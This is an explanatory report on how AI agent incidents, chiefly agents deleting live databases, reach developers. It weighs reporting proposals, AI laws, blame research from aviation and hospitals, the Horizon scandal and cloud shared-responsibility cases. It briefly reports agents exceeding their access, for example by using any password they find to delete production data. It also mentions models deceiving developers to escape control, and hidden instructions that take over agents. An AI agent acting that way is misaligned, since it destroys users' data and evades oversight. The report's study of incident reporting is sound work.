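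In March 2026, OpenAI opened a separate bounty for safety problems that are not security flaws, including problems with its agents. This comes closer to covering ordinary misbehaviour, although the programme concentrates on abuse, such as hidden instructions that take over an agent. A user who lost files during a routine clean-up would still have to show material harm and give OpenAI something it could reproduce. Most such users just want their files back and are unlikely to do that work.

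### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) argues that flaw reporting for general-purpose AI lags far behind reporting for software security. The paper, written by specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy, proposes three changes to create a broader reporting system.

They want a standard form for flaw reports, and rules of conduct for the researchers who submit them, so that a company can sort and reproduce the flaws more easily. A useful report of a deletion would include the version of the model and the tool, the exact request, the agent's permissions and the commands it ran. The developer could then give another model the same access and see whether it does the same thing. Without the permissions, the developer could not tell a case like Lemos's, which involved a mistaken database address, from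 one in which the model went looking for a live database.

They also ask developers to run disclosure programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws and offer a legal "safe harbour", a promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith. Without that promise, testing whether an agent will delete a protected database may break the terms of service. The protection matters less to people like Shumer, who discovered the fault when they lost their files during normal use.

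Their last proposal is shared infrastructure that passes a report to everyone it may affect. They point out that some flaws, including many jailbreaks, carry over from one company's model to another's. The PocketOS deletion illustrates why this could help even when a flaw stays within one model. Crane's report concerned Cursor, Railway and Anthropic, but he had to contact companies separately and relied on a public post to get attention. A shared centre could have sent all three the same record on Friday evening.

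A session record from PocketOS might contain customers' bookings, passwords and details of unrepaired weaknesses, so such a centre would need permission to share it and a secure place to keep it. Developers might also worry about giving competitors and claimants' lawyers a list of their models' failures. These are good reasons to remove private data and restrict access, but weaker reasons to have no shared channel.

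Companies have adopted the proposals only in part. OpenAI's safety bounty is a step towards wider disclosure programmes, but each developer still decides what its own programme covers, and there seems to be no shared centre that passes ordinary deletion reports between tool makers and developers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into law.

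### What the law requires

A voluntary reporting system misses incidents that people would rather not disclose. Several laws now require reports about AI incidents, but lawmakers mostly wrote them with larger disasters in mind than the loss of a database.

| Rule | Who must report | Status in December 2026 | Would a deleted company database count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 26, 72 and 73 | Deployers and providers of high-risk systems | Delayed until December 2027 or August 2028 | Only in a high-risk system, and only if the harm is serious |
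| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | In force | Possibly, as serious harm to property |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | In force | Almost certainly not |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Takes effect in January 2027 | Almost certainly not |
| EU data protection law | The organisation responsible for the personal data | In force | Often, if it held personal data |

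The three articles in the first row would create the most direct route for information to pass from a deployer to the company behind a system. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system and to inform its provider immediately if they identify a serious incident. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after its sale. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner for the most serious ones.

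Few coding agents will fall under these rules. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. For example, an agent that tidies a bookshop's orders would not be high-risk. They note that the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

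Even where Article 26 applies, the deployer's report may not reach the company that trained the model. The "provider" of a high-risk system is usually the company that puts the finished system on the market under its own name. In a chain like the one at PocketOS, the provider would be the tool maker, which would then decide whether to tell the developer.

Article 55 applies directly to developers whose models are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They have to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. It is uncertain whether a deleted database is "property" and how much of it an agent has to destroy before the harm is "serious".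 PocketOS's loss might have qualified if Railway had not recovered the data, but a few hours without bookings probably would not. Developers can report only incidents they know about, so this duty depends on the same complaints and session records that business contracts often keep from them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the largest and most capable ones) to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. But the law covers only incidents that involve death or injury, a catastrophic risk that materialises, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A catastrophic risk means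 more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident involving Lemos's database was far less serious than those the law covers.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. Lawmakers amended the act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Its reporting threshold is also catastrophic harm, so the shorter deadline doesn't help a company that has lost its orders.

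These thresholds are defensible because an emergency office that received every accidental deletion would struggle to find the reports that needed an urgent response. But a model-level defect can do a lot of damage through small accidents, none of which meets a threshold by itself. If the same shortcut cost 10,000 businesses $5,000 each, the total would be $50 million, and the state laws would still not require the developer to report anything.

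The law most likely to apply to a European bookshop is the General Data Protection Regulation, which does not mention AI. Under it, the accidental loss of personal data is a data breach, and the organisation responsible for the data must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours unless the loss is unlikely to put people at risk. If the deleted orders included customers' names and addresses, the shop's owner might have to send the authority a description of the accident, its likely consequences and the measures taken in response. The rule does not require the owner to send a copy to the company that trained the model.

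## Do people report less when they expect to be blamed?

When an agent deletes a bookshop's live orders, the law is unlikely to require the owner to tell the developer. The owner may not bother to report it if the developer is likely to reply that the password gave the agent too much access. But being blamed could also give the owner a reason to complain loudly.

### How blame could hide a defect

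A useful report has to mention the agent's permissions, in a sentence like "I gave it a password that opened both databases." This is embarrassing for an owner who works alone, and it can be worse for an employee, because the manager who reads the report may also decide on promotions. If only deployers are blamed, the reporter has admitted full fault by writing that sentence, and what the agent did next hardly affects who is blamed.

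The report may also be used in court, because customers who sue the shop over their lost orders can have their lawyers ask for whatever the owner wrote to the developer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, argues that companies hide investigators' findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and that this already happens in cyber insurance. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that organisations are unsure what liability they take on when they document and share an incident. A developer that expected to pay for every deletion would also have a reason to keep its findings quiet, so moving all the blame to developers might only mean that they, rather than deployers, withhold information.

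An investigation can also end too early. Suppose the owner replaces the password with one that opens only the test copy. The agent never deletes live orders again, so the password seems to have been the whole problem. But the agent may still try any password it finds, in this shop and in others, and the owner has no reason to look into that because this shop is now safe.

Even a complaint that reaches the developer may not be recorded as a problem with the model. If support staff file it under "access problem", a researcher who later searches for destructive behaviour won't find it. What gets recorded depends largely on the form. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes an OECD reporting framework that has categories for human error and overreliance, and lets people describe failures of the model. The bookshop's owner could record both causes there, but would probably record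 only the password if the form had room for just one.

### How blame could bring more reports

A company that loses its customers' data has to explain the loss to them, and it looks less careless if the agent did something outrageous. Jer Crane's public post about PocketOS, which included the agent's "confession", helped present the agent's behavior that way. A founder who didn't expect to be blamed might have sent a private support request instead.

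The net effect depends on how many people react in each way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 deployers lose data and 100 of them would write to the developer if they weren't blamed. If blame stops 40 of those from writing but prompts 10 others to complain, the developer hears of 100 − 40 + 10 = 70 cases. If it prompts 60 others instead of 10, the developer hears of 120. And if support staff file half of the 70 as access problems, only 35 are recorded as problems with the model.

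### Studies of AI incidents

No published study seems to have measured whether companies that deploy AI report less when they expect blame. The closest is *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which analysed all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, and the 4,743 reports about them, by developer, deployer and harmed group. It looked more closely at the 48 incidents (about 5 percent) for which the database recorded a response from a developer, a deployer or someone else. The data can help show how companies behave once an incident is public, but not how many deployers kept quiet about other incidents, because every incident in the database had already been publicised.

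*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which is about India, lists several fears that might discourage reporting, including legal consequences, lost clients and supervisors' reactions. It also lists limited awareness of AI incident reporting. These obstacles are plausible, but the list doesn't show how many reports each one prevents. The best measurements come from fields where blame has been a concern for much longer.

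### "Pilot error" and the altimeter

In the 1940s, people blamed "pilot error" for most air crashes. At Wright Field in Ohio, the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones asked American pilots to describe mistakes they had made or watched someone else make. The U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947) contains their analysis of 270 errors in reading instruments. They interviewed 50 pilots individually and another 50 in groups, and received 524 printed forms, 187 of which described such an error. All the accounts were anonymous.

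Thirty-six pilots described misreading the altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet, which was the most common mistake. The altimeter's three pointers shared one dial and together had to show about 2,000 different intervals. Pilots who misread it usually thought they were higher than they were. One pilot described taking over from a copilot who kept descending on a dark night. The pilot admitted that this "might seem extremely stupid", but had seen it happen before. Both experienced pilots and students made these errors. Fitts and Jones concluded that better instruments could eliminate most of them.

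They also studied 460 accounts of mistakes with aircraft controls, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today’s Planes Safer* (2022). A newspaper story from the period, *Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, very probably describes the same research. Half of the errors involved using the wrong control, and one in eight involved confusing the wing flap control with the wheel control. In most aircraft these two controls were close together, and sometimes they had the same shape.

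This research doesn't show that blame had been suppressing reports, because Fitts and Jones didn't compare anonymous accounts with signed ones. They also assumed from the start that design caused many of the errors. But their work does show how much a true explanation can leave out. The pilots had misread their altimeters, and any one of those mistakes looked like carelessness. The altimeter itself looked like the problem only after someone had collected 36 accounts of the same mistake. In the same way, one bookshop's deletion looks like the result of a bad password, even if the agent takes the same shortcut in hundreds of shops.

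Fitts and Jones looked for design faults without excusing the pilots. They thought their results could also help the air force select and train pilots better.

### Denmark and the Netherlands

Denmark changed its law in 2001 to encourage pilots and air traffic controllers to report their mistakes. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), which draws on an account by an investigator at the Danish air traffic company Naviair, fear of punishment had kept controllers from reporting when aircraft came too close together. Under the new law, people who report an incident within 72 hours are safe from prosecution and from discipline by their employer. The protection doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law also makes it an offence to reveal a reporter's identity or to fail to report an incident.

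Denmark presented the results of its non-punitive reporting system to ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). Reports of operational problems rose by more than 75 percent. In 2002, the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds, about 24 percent of which concerned air traffic control. Many of these described types of incident that people had not reported before. The reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle could have ended up on a runway by mistake, and the authority and service providers acted on them.

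Denmark made reporting compulsory, confidential and free from punishment all at once, so the increase in reports is weaker evidence against blame than it appears. Some of the extra reports may have come from people who feared a fine for staying silent. The Danish paper doesn't separate these effects.

Under the law, if a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller also has to report it to get immunity. Two people who know about the same incident therefore each have a reason to report it rather than rely on the other's silence. The deployer and the tool maker may both know that an agent deleted something, but neither gains any protection by telling the developer.

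Incident reports from Dutch air traffic controllers halved after the authorities prosecuted three controllers in 2000, the Dutch air traffic agency said, according to an editorial in FlightGlobal. The prosecution concerned a 1998 incident at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, in which a Delta Air Lines aircraft had to abandon its take-off in poor visibility when its pilots saw another aircraft, as Moxon recounts. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, had not seen such a drop across the continent, which is consistent with a cause specific to the Netherlands. But the figure comes from the controllers' own employer, and the editorial doesn't give the number of reports before and after.

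*What Is the Relationship Between the Increased Use of the Penal Code* (Houtman, 2009), a master's thesis based on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires, also connects tougher prosecution with less willingness to report in some fields. In one conversation, however, a young pilot said she would tell the police everything after a fatal collision, and was appalled to learn that her honesty could lead to her arrest. People can't be deterred by a risk they don't know about. If the same is true of deployers, one well-publicised case of blame may discourage more reports than a contract clause that few of them have read.

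### Hospital wards

Amy Edmondson, a researcher on organisations, found that well-led hospital units had more drug errors, though she had expected them to have fewer. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises her 1996 study of eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days. Separately, 159 staff answered a survey about their units. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher error rates, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

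Edmondson's explanation was that staff in open units were more willing to report their errors. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse in one of the punitive units who had made an error: "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad." How investigators found the errors also supports this explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors they knew about only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for errors they also found in patients' charts, which could easily be chance with only eight units. If staff in the open units had simply made more errors, the correlation for errors also found in charts should have been stronger.

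The survey also included the statement "If you make a mistake in this unit it is held against you." Units whose staff disagreed tended to have higher error rates, but the correlation was 0.44 and not statistically significant. Fear of blame may be just one of several differences between open and closed units. Edmondson also couldn't separate how often people made errors from how often someone detected them. A developer comparing complaints from its customers has the same difficulty, because the customer with the most complaints may be the most candid.

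A more recent study, *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, asked 232 nurses why they had not reported some of their own contacts with patients' blood or other body fluids. The table shows how many strongly agreed with some of the possible reasons.

| Reason for not reporting | Strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| Fear of blame or of seeming careless | 44.8% |
| Fear for appraisal, contract or promotion | 42.2% |
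| Process too long or complicated | 37.9% |
| Too busy to leave clinical duties | 36.2% |

When the nurses had to choose one main reason, 13.8 percent chose the long or complicated process and 12.5 percent chose fear of blame. So blame matters, but inconvenience may matter about as much. The nurses thought removing blame would help, and 59.1 percent favoured an explicit no-blame policy. The survey recorded these opinions but didn't test whether such a policy would change their behaviour.

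A psychiatric nurse interviewed for *Perceptions and Enhancement Needs of Psychiatric Nurses on Patient Safety Competency* said that the analysis after a report "usually ends up placing the blame on us nurses", so people avoided reporting some incidents and the problems remained. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of the English health service, found that some mental health staff believed incident reports were mainly meant to assign blame. The same review describes ambulance services where reporting had improved as staff came to feel more supported. Fear of blame recurs across these studies, but most rely on staff's accounts of their own behaviour.

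### A rule that asks for user errors

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) requires American hospitals and manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device "may have" caused or contributed to, even if the user made a mistake. It lists "user error" among the ways a device can contribute, along with malfunction, poor design and labelling.

When the FDA (1995), the US agency that regulates medical devices, was preparing the rule, one critic objected that people would report events caused by incorrect use rather than by the device. The agency replied that injuries from user error may mean the device lacks adequate instructions or warnings, and that reports of them can reveal a need for better labels. It needed the reports to find out whether the device had helped to cause the mistake. The agency was also interested in the design of the equipment.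 *Human Factors and Medical Devices* (Rachlin, 1995), published in a bulletin for hospitals the same year, described a discipline that tries to reduce human error through design.

The FDA also rejected other limits on reporting. Some critics wanted to require reports only when the device was a direct cause or a significant factor. Others wanted to exclude harms already expected from a device, but the agency answered that it still needed to know how often those harms happened and how severe they were. By the same reasoning, a known warning that full access is dangerous wouldn't be enough to leave an agent's deletion out of the count. However, the rule doesn't require a report if a qualified person can reasonably conclude that the device did not contribute to the event.

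The reports also go to the manufacturer, which can repair the device. A hospital must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, within ten working days. The rule also addresses the fear of lawsuits, since under it a report is not necessarily an admission that the device or the hospital's staff caused the harm. A similar rule for agents would let the bookshop's owner report the deletion without conceding that the password was the only cause.

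But hospitals often didn't report. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, compared reports from hospitals and similar facilities with reports from manufacturers. It found about 5,000 device-related deaths in fiscal years 1992 to 1995 that manufacturers had reported to the FDA but facilities had not, although the law may have required facilities to report them. The GAO said facilities' reports were few and poor in quality partly because the FDA had been slow to finish the rule and had not regularly explained it. A rule that counts user error can change what people report only if they know about it and follow it.

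### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office blamed sub-postmasters, who ran its branches, for shortfalls shown by its accounting software, Horizon, for more than a decade while people at Fujitsu, the software's supplier, knew that it had faults. It prosecuted sub-postmasters over these shortfalls from 2000 to 2015, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and that thousands more were wrongly suspended or lost their contracts.

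Some of the losses shown by the Post Office's Horizon IT system were false. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who leads the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, found in its *Final Report Volume 1* (2025) that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that this could happen. He also found that some senior Post Office employees knew this or should have known it, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction" that Horizon's data was accurate. A new version in 2010 also sometimes showed false losses, and a number of people at both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew.

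In its closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry in December 2024, the Post Office said that people there had come to believe that Horizon had no bugs and that any problems were "due to user error or dishonesty". If a bug caused shortfalls in one branch after another, people who believed this would see each shortfall as further evidence that sub-postmasters were careless or dishonest.

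Some people at Fujitsu knew about the defect from the beginning, so this is not a case of a developer that never heard about it. It is also hard to tell whether the Post Office blamed sub-postmasters because it trusted Horizon or kept defending Horizon because it had already blamed them. Probably both happened. After the first convictions, admitting that Horizon could show a loss that had not occurred would also have cast doubt on those convictions. Williams left the detailed evidence of who knew what to a later volume, and by July 2026 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had published only the first.

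A company that publicly blames "user error, not AI" has a much milder version of the Post Office's problem. If its engineers later find that the model often makes unauthorised deletions, they can't report this to the developer without contradicting their employer. But an admission wouldn't undermine criminal convictions, as it would have at the Post Office.

### Do these findings apply to AI agents?

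In all of these settings, blame can fall on someone who can't repair the design. They differ more in where the reports go.

| Setting | Who tends to get the blame | Who can repair the design | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940s cockpits | Pilot | Air force and aircraft makers | Psychologists, anonymously |
| Danish aviation | Pilot or controller | Airlines, airports and air traffic services | Regulator, in confidence |
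| Hospital wards | Nurse | Hospital | Hospital |
| Medical devices | Hospital staff | Manufacturer | Manufacturer and FDA |
| Horizon | Sub-postmaster | Fujitsu | Post Office |
| AI agents | Deployer or its engineer | Developer or tool maker | Often the tool maker |

An engineer who runs an agent at a large company is in much the same position as a nurse or a controller. The engineer has to report problems to an employer who can punish mistakes, and the employer then decides whether to tell anyone outside the company. If Edmondson's findings carry over, some teams will report far more than others in the same company, and much of the difference will be due to their managers.

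This evidence applies less well to the bookshop's owner. Nobody can discipline the owner or take away a licence, and the developer depends on its customers more than the Post Office depended on any one sub-postmaster. The owner mainly risks a lawsuit or some mockery, and losing the orders is a reason to complain. But the nurses in the blood-exposure survey stayed silent even though they also had a personal reason to report, because they were at risk of infection.

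Agents also leave better evidence than people do. A mistake that a controller never mentions may leave little trace unless someone checks the recordings. A coding agent's commands normally stay in a session record, though the developer often can't see that record.

The effect of blame on reporting may depend most on whether the event was a disaster or a close call. The Danish protections exclude accidents, so the extra reports were about close calls. The equivalent for an agent would be trying the live database's password and failing, or deleting orders that the owner restores from a backup an hour later. The owner then has no angry customers and nothing to explain in public, but reporting the event would still mean admitting to the careless password. Blame may therefore increase complaints about the worst deletions while suppressing reports of minor ones, which are probably much more common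 and could warn the developer earlier.

Deployers can be held responsible without punishing the people who report. Denmark protected individuals who reported, but they could still face retraining or lose their certification if safety required it. A company could likewise promise not to punish an engineer who reports that an agent deleted data, and still compensate the customers who lost it. Paying compensation would preserve the company's reason to keep backups and restrict access. The evidence from aviation and hospitals is mainly about people who fear for their own jobs or freedom. It is much weaker evidence of whether a company becomes secretive when it has to pay.

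Tool makers could test part of this directly. After the 250-gigabyte deletion in May, Cursor's representative asked whether the user had set commands to run automatically. Cursor needs to know that, but a user may hear the question as an accusation. A tool maker could randomly choose half of its users to be asked about their settings at the start of the report form, and ask the rest after they describe what the agent did. It could then compare how many in each group finish the form, to learn whether a small hint of blame makes users less likely to finish a report.

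## How has cloud security divided responsibility between provider and customer?

Cloud companies and their customers were arguing over badly configured systems long before AI agents could delete data. Each large provider publishes a *shared responsibility model*, which divides security duties between the provider and its customers. These models make customers responsible for the settings they choose, much as deployer-only blame does. But in three well-known cases where customers had left something open, the provider first pointed to the customers' settings and later changed its own product.

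### Where AWS draws the line

Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the company handles security "of" the cloud and the customer handles security "in" it. AWS protects the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services. Customers protect their own data and decide who can access it.

The division depends on the type of service. EC2 rents out virtual servers, and the customer has to install the operating system's security updates and set up the firewall. S3 stores files in containers called buckets. AWS runs the operating system underneath S3, so the customer has no updates to install but still has to set the access permissions. If the bookshop ran its order database on an EC2 server, a missed update would be the owner's failure. If it kept the orders as files in S3, a missed update would be AWS's failure, but leaving the bucket open to the public would still be the owner's.

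AWS has also changed how it describes this division of responsibility. In an unofficial copy of an earlier version, AWS grouped S3 with EC2 as services for which customers do "all of the necessary security configuration and management tasks". The current version puts S3 in a separate group, for which AWS does more of the work. Customers are responsible for access permissions in both versions.

A division like this is useful because a duty assigned to nobody tends not to get done. But it only settles who has to do each job, and a provider can assign a job to its customers while making that job easy to get wrong.

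### The 99 percent forecast

The best-known claim about who is at fault for cloud security failures comes from the research firm Gartner. It predicted that through 2025, "99% of cloud security failures will be the customer's fault" (Panetta, 2019, *Is the Cloud Secure?*). TechRadar's *The public cloud is not safe* quotes an earlier Gartner prediction of 95 percent by 2020, and CIS's *Cloud Security and the Shared Responsibility Model* (2020) quotes one of at least 95 percent through 2022.

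The figure was a forecast, not a measurement, and Panetta gives no data or method for it. In the earlier report, Gartner reasoned that only a small percentage of incidents had come from vulnerabilities that were the provider's fault. Palo Alto Networks' *Cloud Security Posture Management Insight* quotes Gartner blaming nearly all successful attacks on customers' "misconfiguration, mismanagement and mistakes". Under this way of counting, the customer gets all the blame when a service works as designed but is easy to misconfigure.

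A percentage also doesn't show how many failures there are. Suppose customers' mistakes cause 990 of 1,000 failures a year, and flaws in the provider's service cause the other 10. If the provider changes a confusing setting and this prevents half of the customers' mistakes, the total falls by almost half, to 505. Customers still cause 495 of those, so their share only falls from 99 to 98 percent.

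Datadog's more recent *State of Cloud Security* (2026) gives a different picture. It cites an estimate by Google Cloud that 44.5 percent of cloud incidents in the first half of 2026 began with an attacker exploiting a software vulnerability. This estimate classifies incidents by how attackers got in rather than by who was at fault, as Gartner's figure does. Many of the vulnerabilities were probably in programs that customers ran and had to update themselves, so Gartner might have counted those incidents as the customer's fault too.

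### Public storage buckets

S3 buckets are private by default, so a public bucket is one that somebody opened. In March 2013, the security company Rapid7 examined 12,328 buckets and found that 1,951 of them, about one in six, were public. *Amazon S3 Users Exposing Data to Public Due to Bad 'Bucket' Settings* (Prince, 2013) reports that the public buckets contained more than 126 billion files. Rapid7 looked through more than 40,000 of these files and found sales records, employees' personal information and database passwords. Companies also use S3 to publish websites, so presumably some of the buckets were meant to be public and fewer than one in six were exposed by mistake.

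ITPro's *AWS S3 problems* argued at the time that users were to blame, not Amazon. Rapid7 researcher Will Vandevanter was less sure, and told Prince that S3's access lists were "slightly complicated and easy to misconfigure". For example, a customer could open a bucket to "authenticated users", which sounds like the company's own staff. iTnews' *AWS warns users about open S3 buckets* explains that the term meant anyone with an AWS account, which was free. Dow Jones exposed the details of at least 2.2 million customers this way in 2017.

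After a series of leaks, AWS at first responded with warnings. In July 2017, it emailed customers who had public storage buckets, and it said in CRN's *AWS Warns Users To Secure Storage Buckets* that customers had "inadvertently configured" the leaking buckets to allow public access. That November, it added a label to its website that marked public buckets. TechTarget's *How to block public access for AWS S3 bucket security* agreed that the leaks were not Amazon's fault, but concluded that "none of this seemed to work".

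A year later, AWS introduced Block Public Access, which overrides any setting that would make a bucket public. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*, it was on by default for new buckets that customers created through the website, but not for those their programs created. Fleishman (2018) pointed out in *Amazon Announces a Security Change That May Help Companies Using AWS* that without that default, the feature would help only companies "attentive enough to know about the new feature".

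AWS began turning the block on for all new buckets on 5 April 2023 (AWS, 2023), and the change had reached every region by 28 April. If a customer's program now tries to make a new bucket public, S3 rejects the request unless the customer has first removed the block, so a single mistake can no longer expose the bucket.

The change came ten years after Rapid7's count, almost six years after the emails, and more than four years after AWS had built the setting. AWS's *Heads-Up*, which announced the change, repeated that buckets had "always been private by default". This was true, including during the years when buckets leaked data.

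AWS changed the default only for new buckets. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, found that the use of blocks on public access was levelling off. In November 2025, AWS gave large organisations a way to apply the block to all their accounts at once. They probably needed it, since access control gets much harder as the number of files and users grows, as Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018) observed in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*.

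### Capital One

In July 2019, the American bank Capital One revealed that an intruder had taken the personal data of about 100 million people in the United States and six million in Canada. The bank kept the data on AWS.

Capital One had misconfigured a firewall, so an intruder could make it send requests on the intruder's behalf, an attack called server-side request forgery (SSRF). The intruder used this to reach AWS's metadata service, which gives each EC2 server temporary credentials for whatever that server is allowed to use. The service answers only requests that come from the server itself, as these did. According to Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), Capital One had also given the firewall too many permissions, so the intruder could use its credentials to list and read the bank's stored files.

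On 13 August, AWS's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that SSRF "was not the primary factor". He blamed the firewall error and said that permissions "likely broader than intended" had made it worse. Amazon described the Kiro engineer's access in almost the same words more than six years later. But according to CIO Dive, Schmidt also said that AWS would start scanning for customers' misconfigured firewalls, so AWS was already taking on some work that its model left to customers.

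Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren were not satisfied, and in October they asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* reports their argument that Google had protected its customers against SSRF since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017, and that a researcher had publicly demonstrated the attack in 2014. They also attached an email as evidence that Amazon already knew about such attacks, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden and Warren to FTC*. The senators wrote that Amazon "shares some responsibility", but did not say that Capital One was blameless.

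AWS called the letter "baseless" and replied that someone with that much access could have used other methods. That point about access may well be right, and it is a good reason to doubt that a safer metadata service would have protected the data. It is a weaker answer to the comparison with Google and Microsoft, because if both competitors had protected their customers against the same mistake for years, AWS could probably have done so at a reasonable cost. Comparing models under equal permissions relies on the same reasoning.

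AWS released a new version of the metadata service on 19 November 2019, 14 weeks after Schmidt's letter. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that a program must first send a PUT request, which misconfigured firewalls very rarely pass on. The program gets back a secret token, which it must attach to every later request. The token normally can't leave the server, because the packet carrying it expires first. The senators' letter can hardly have prompted the new version, since AWS must have been working on it for some time.

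AWS still described the old version as "fully secure" and left both versions switched on. The new one therefore gave full protection only to customers who turned the old one off, and few did. Datadog's *From detection to enforcement* reports that only 21 percent of EC2 servers enforced the new version in 2023 and 32 percent in 2024. Tafani-Dereeper puts the share at half in 2025. Customers had some excuse, because older programs depended on the old version and large companies such as Slack found the move laborious. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023) announced that from mid-2024, about five years after the breach, new types of server would accept only the new version unless the customer chose otherwise.

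### Snowflake

Snowflake stores and analyses large amounts of data for other companies. From mid-April 2024, thieves logged in to its customers' accounts with passwords that they had bought or that malicious software had collected. A stolen password was enough because the targeted accounts did not use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. On 27 May, a group called ShinyHunters offered 560 million stolen records for sale, according to *Breach Debrief* (Bin, 2024).

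In early June, Snowflake and two security firms it had called in said they had found no evidence that a "vulnerability, misconfiguration, or breach" of its platform was the cause, Cybersecurity Dive reported. This seems to have been correct. But Snowflake also said it was developing a plan to require its customers to use stronger security controls, according to ThreatDown.

Snowflake made MFA the default for new accounts from October 2024, about four months after its first statement. Making it compulsory for existing customers took much longer. Snowflake first promised to block password-only logins by November 2025. In May 2025, Snowflake (2025) gave March 2026 as the date for requiring MFA everywhere, and the company later moved the final deadline to August and then October 2026. It said the last delay was because customers had found the original timetable too complex. People now need a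 second proof of identity whenever they use a password, and programs can't use passwords at all, apart from some exceptions such as trial accounts.

| Case | Provider's early position | Safeguard available | Default for new systems | Compulsory for existing customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | July 2017: customers opened the buckets by mistake | November 2018 | April 2023 | No |
| Capital One | August 2019: SSRF was not the primary factor | November 2019 | Mid-2024 | No |
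| Snowflake | June 2024: no sign of a fault in the platform | Before the thefts | October 2024 | By October 2026 |

Neither company had to take back its early position to make these changes. Customers had opened the buckets, but AWS could still make them harder to open. Railway did something similar after the PocketOS deletion, in days rather than years.

Blaming customers also did less to hide these problems than blaming deployers might do to hide problems with agents. Rapid7 could count public buckets without help from AWS or its customers, and later leaks became public because other researchers looked for them. Outsiders can't scan the internet for databases that an agent has deleted, because the evidence is in private session records. Finding out about those deletions depends much more on what deployers choose to report.

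### Shared fate and secure by design

Some security specialists came to see the 99 percent figure as a criticism of providers. Security Boulevard's *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?* (2021) argues that if nearly all failures are the customer's fault, something needs to change, because providers have more money, knowledge and staff for hard security problems than their customers do. In Google's version of this idea, called "shared fate", the provider offers safe defaults and ready-made secure set-ups, and keeps helping customers after they sign up. Since 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has asked software makers to take ownership of their customers' security, a similar principle it calls "secure by design". Snowflake announced its first MFA deadline as part of a pledge it had made to CISA.

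Defaults matter because most people keep them. Datadog's 2026 study found that 97 percent of organisations using Microsoft's cloud service for running AI models keep its default setting, which creates long-lived access keys automatically. On Amazon's equivalent service, Bedrock, only 17 percent of organisations use such keys. The comparison isn't exact, because having a key is different from using one, but customer carelessness is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

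Defenders of the older model reply that customers still have to configure their systems, whatever the provider does. AWS can't tell whether a bucket holds a public website or a hospital's records, and it has to let the website's owner make the bucket public. Stricter defaults can also break working systems, which is why AWS kept the old metadata service and why Snowflake's customers wanted more time. Even as cloud infrastructure became more secure, problems in customers' own systems "did not dwindle", according to Security Boulevard's *Use Cloud Securely* (2022).

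All of this is true, and supporters of shared fate can accept it. They want providers to reduce how often mistakes happen and how much harm they do, which still leaves customers with plenty to do. The reply works only against the view that the provider should do everything.

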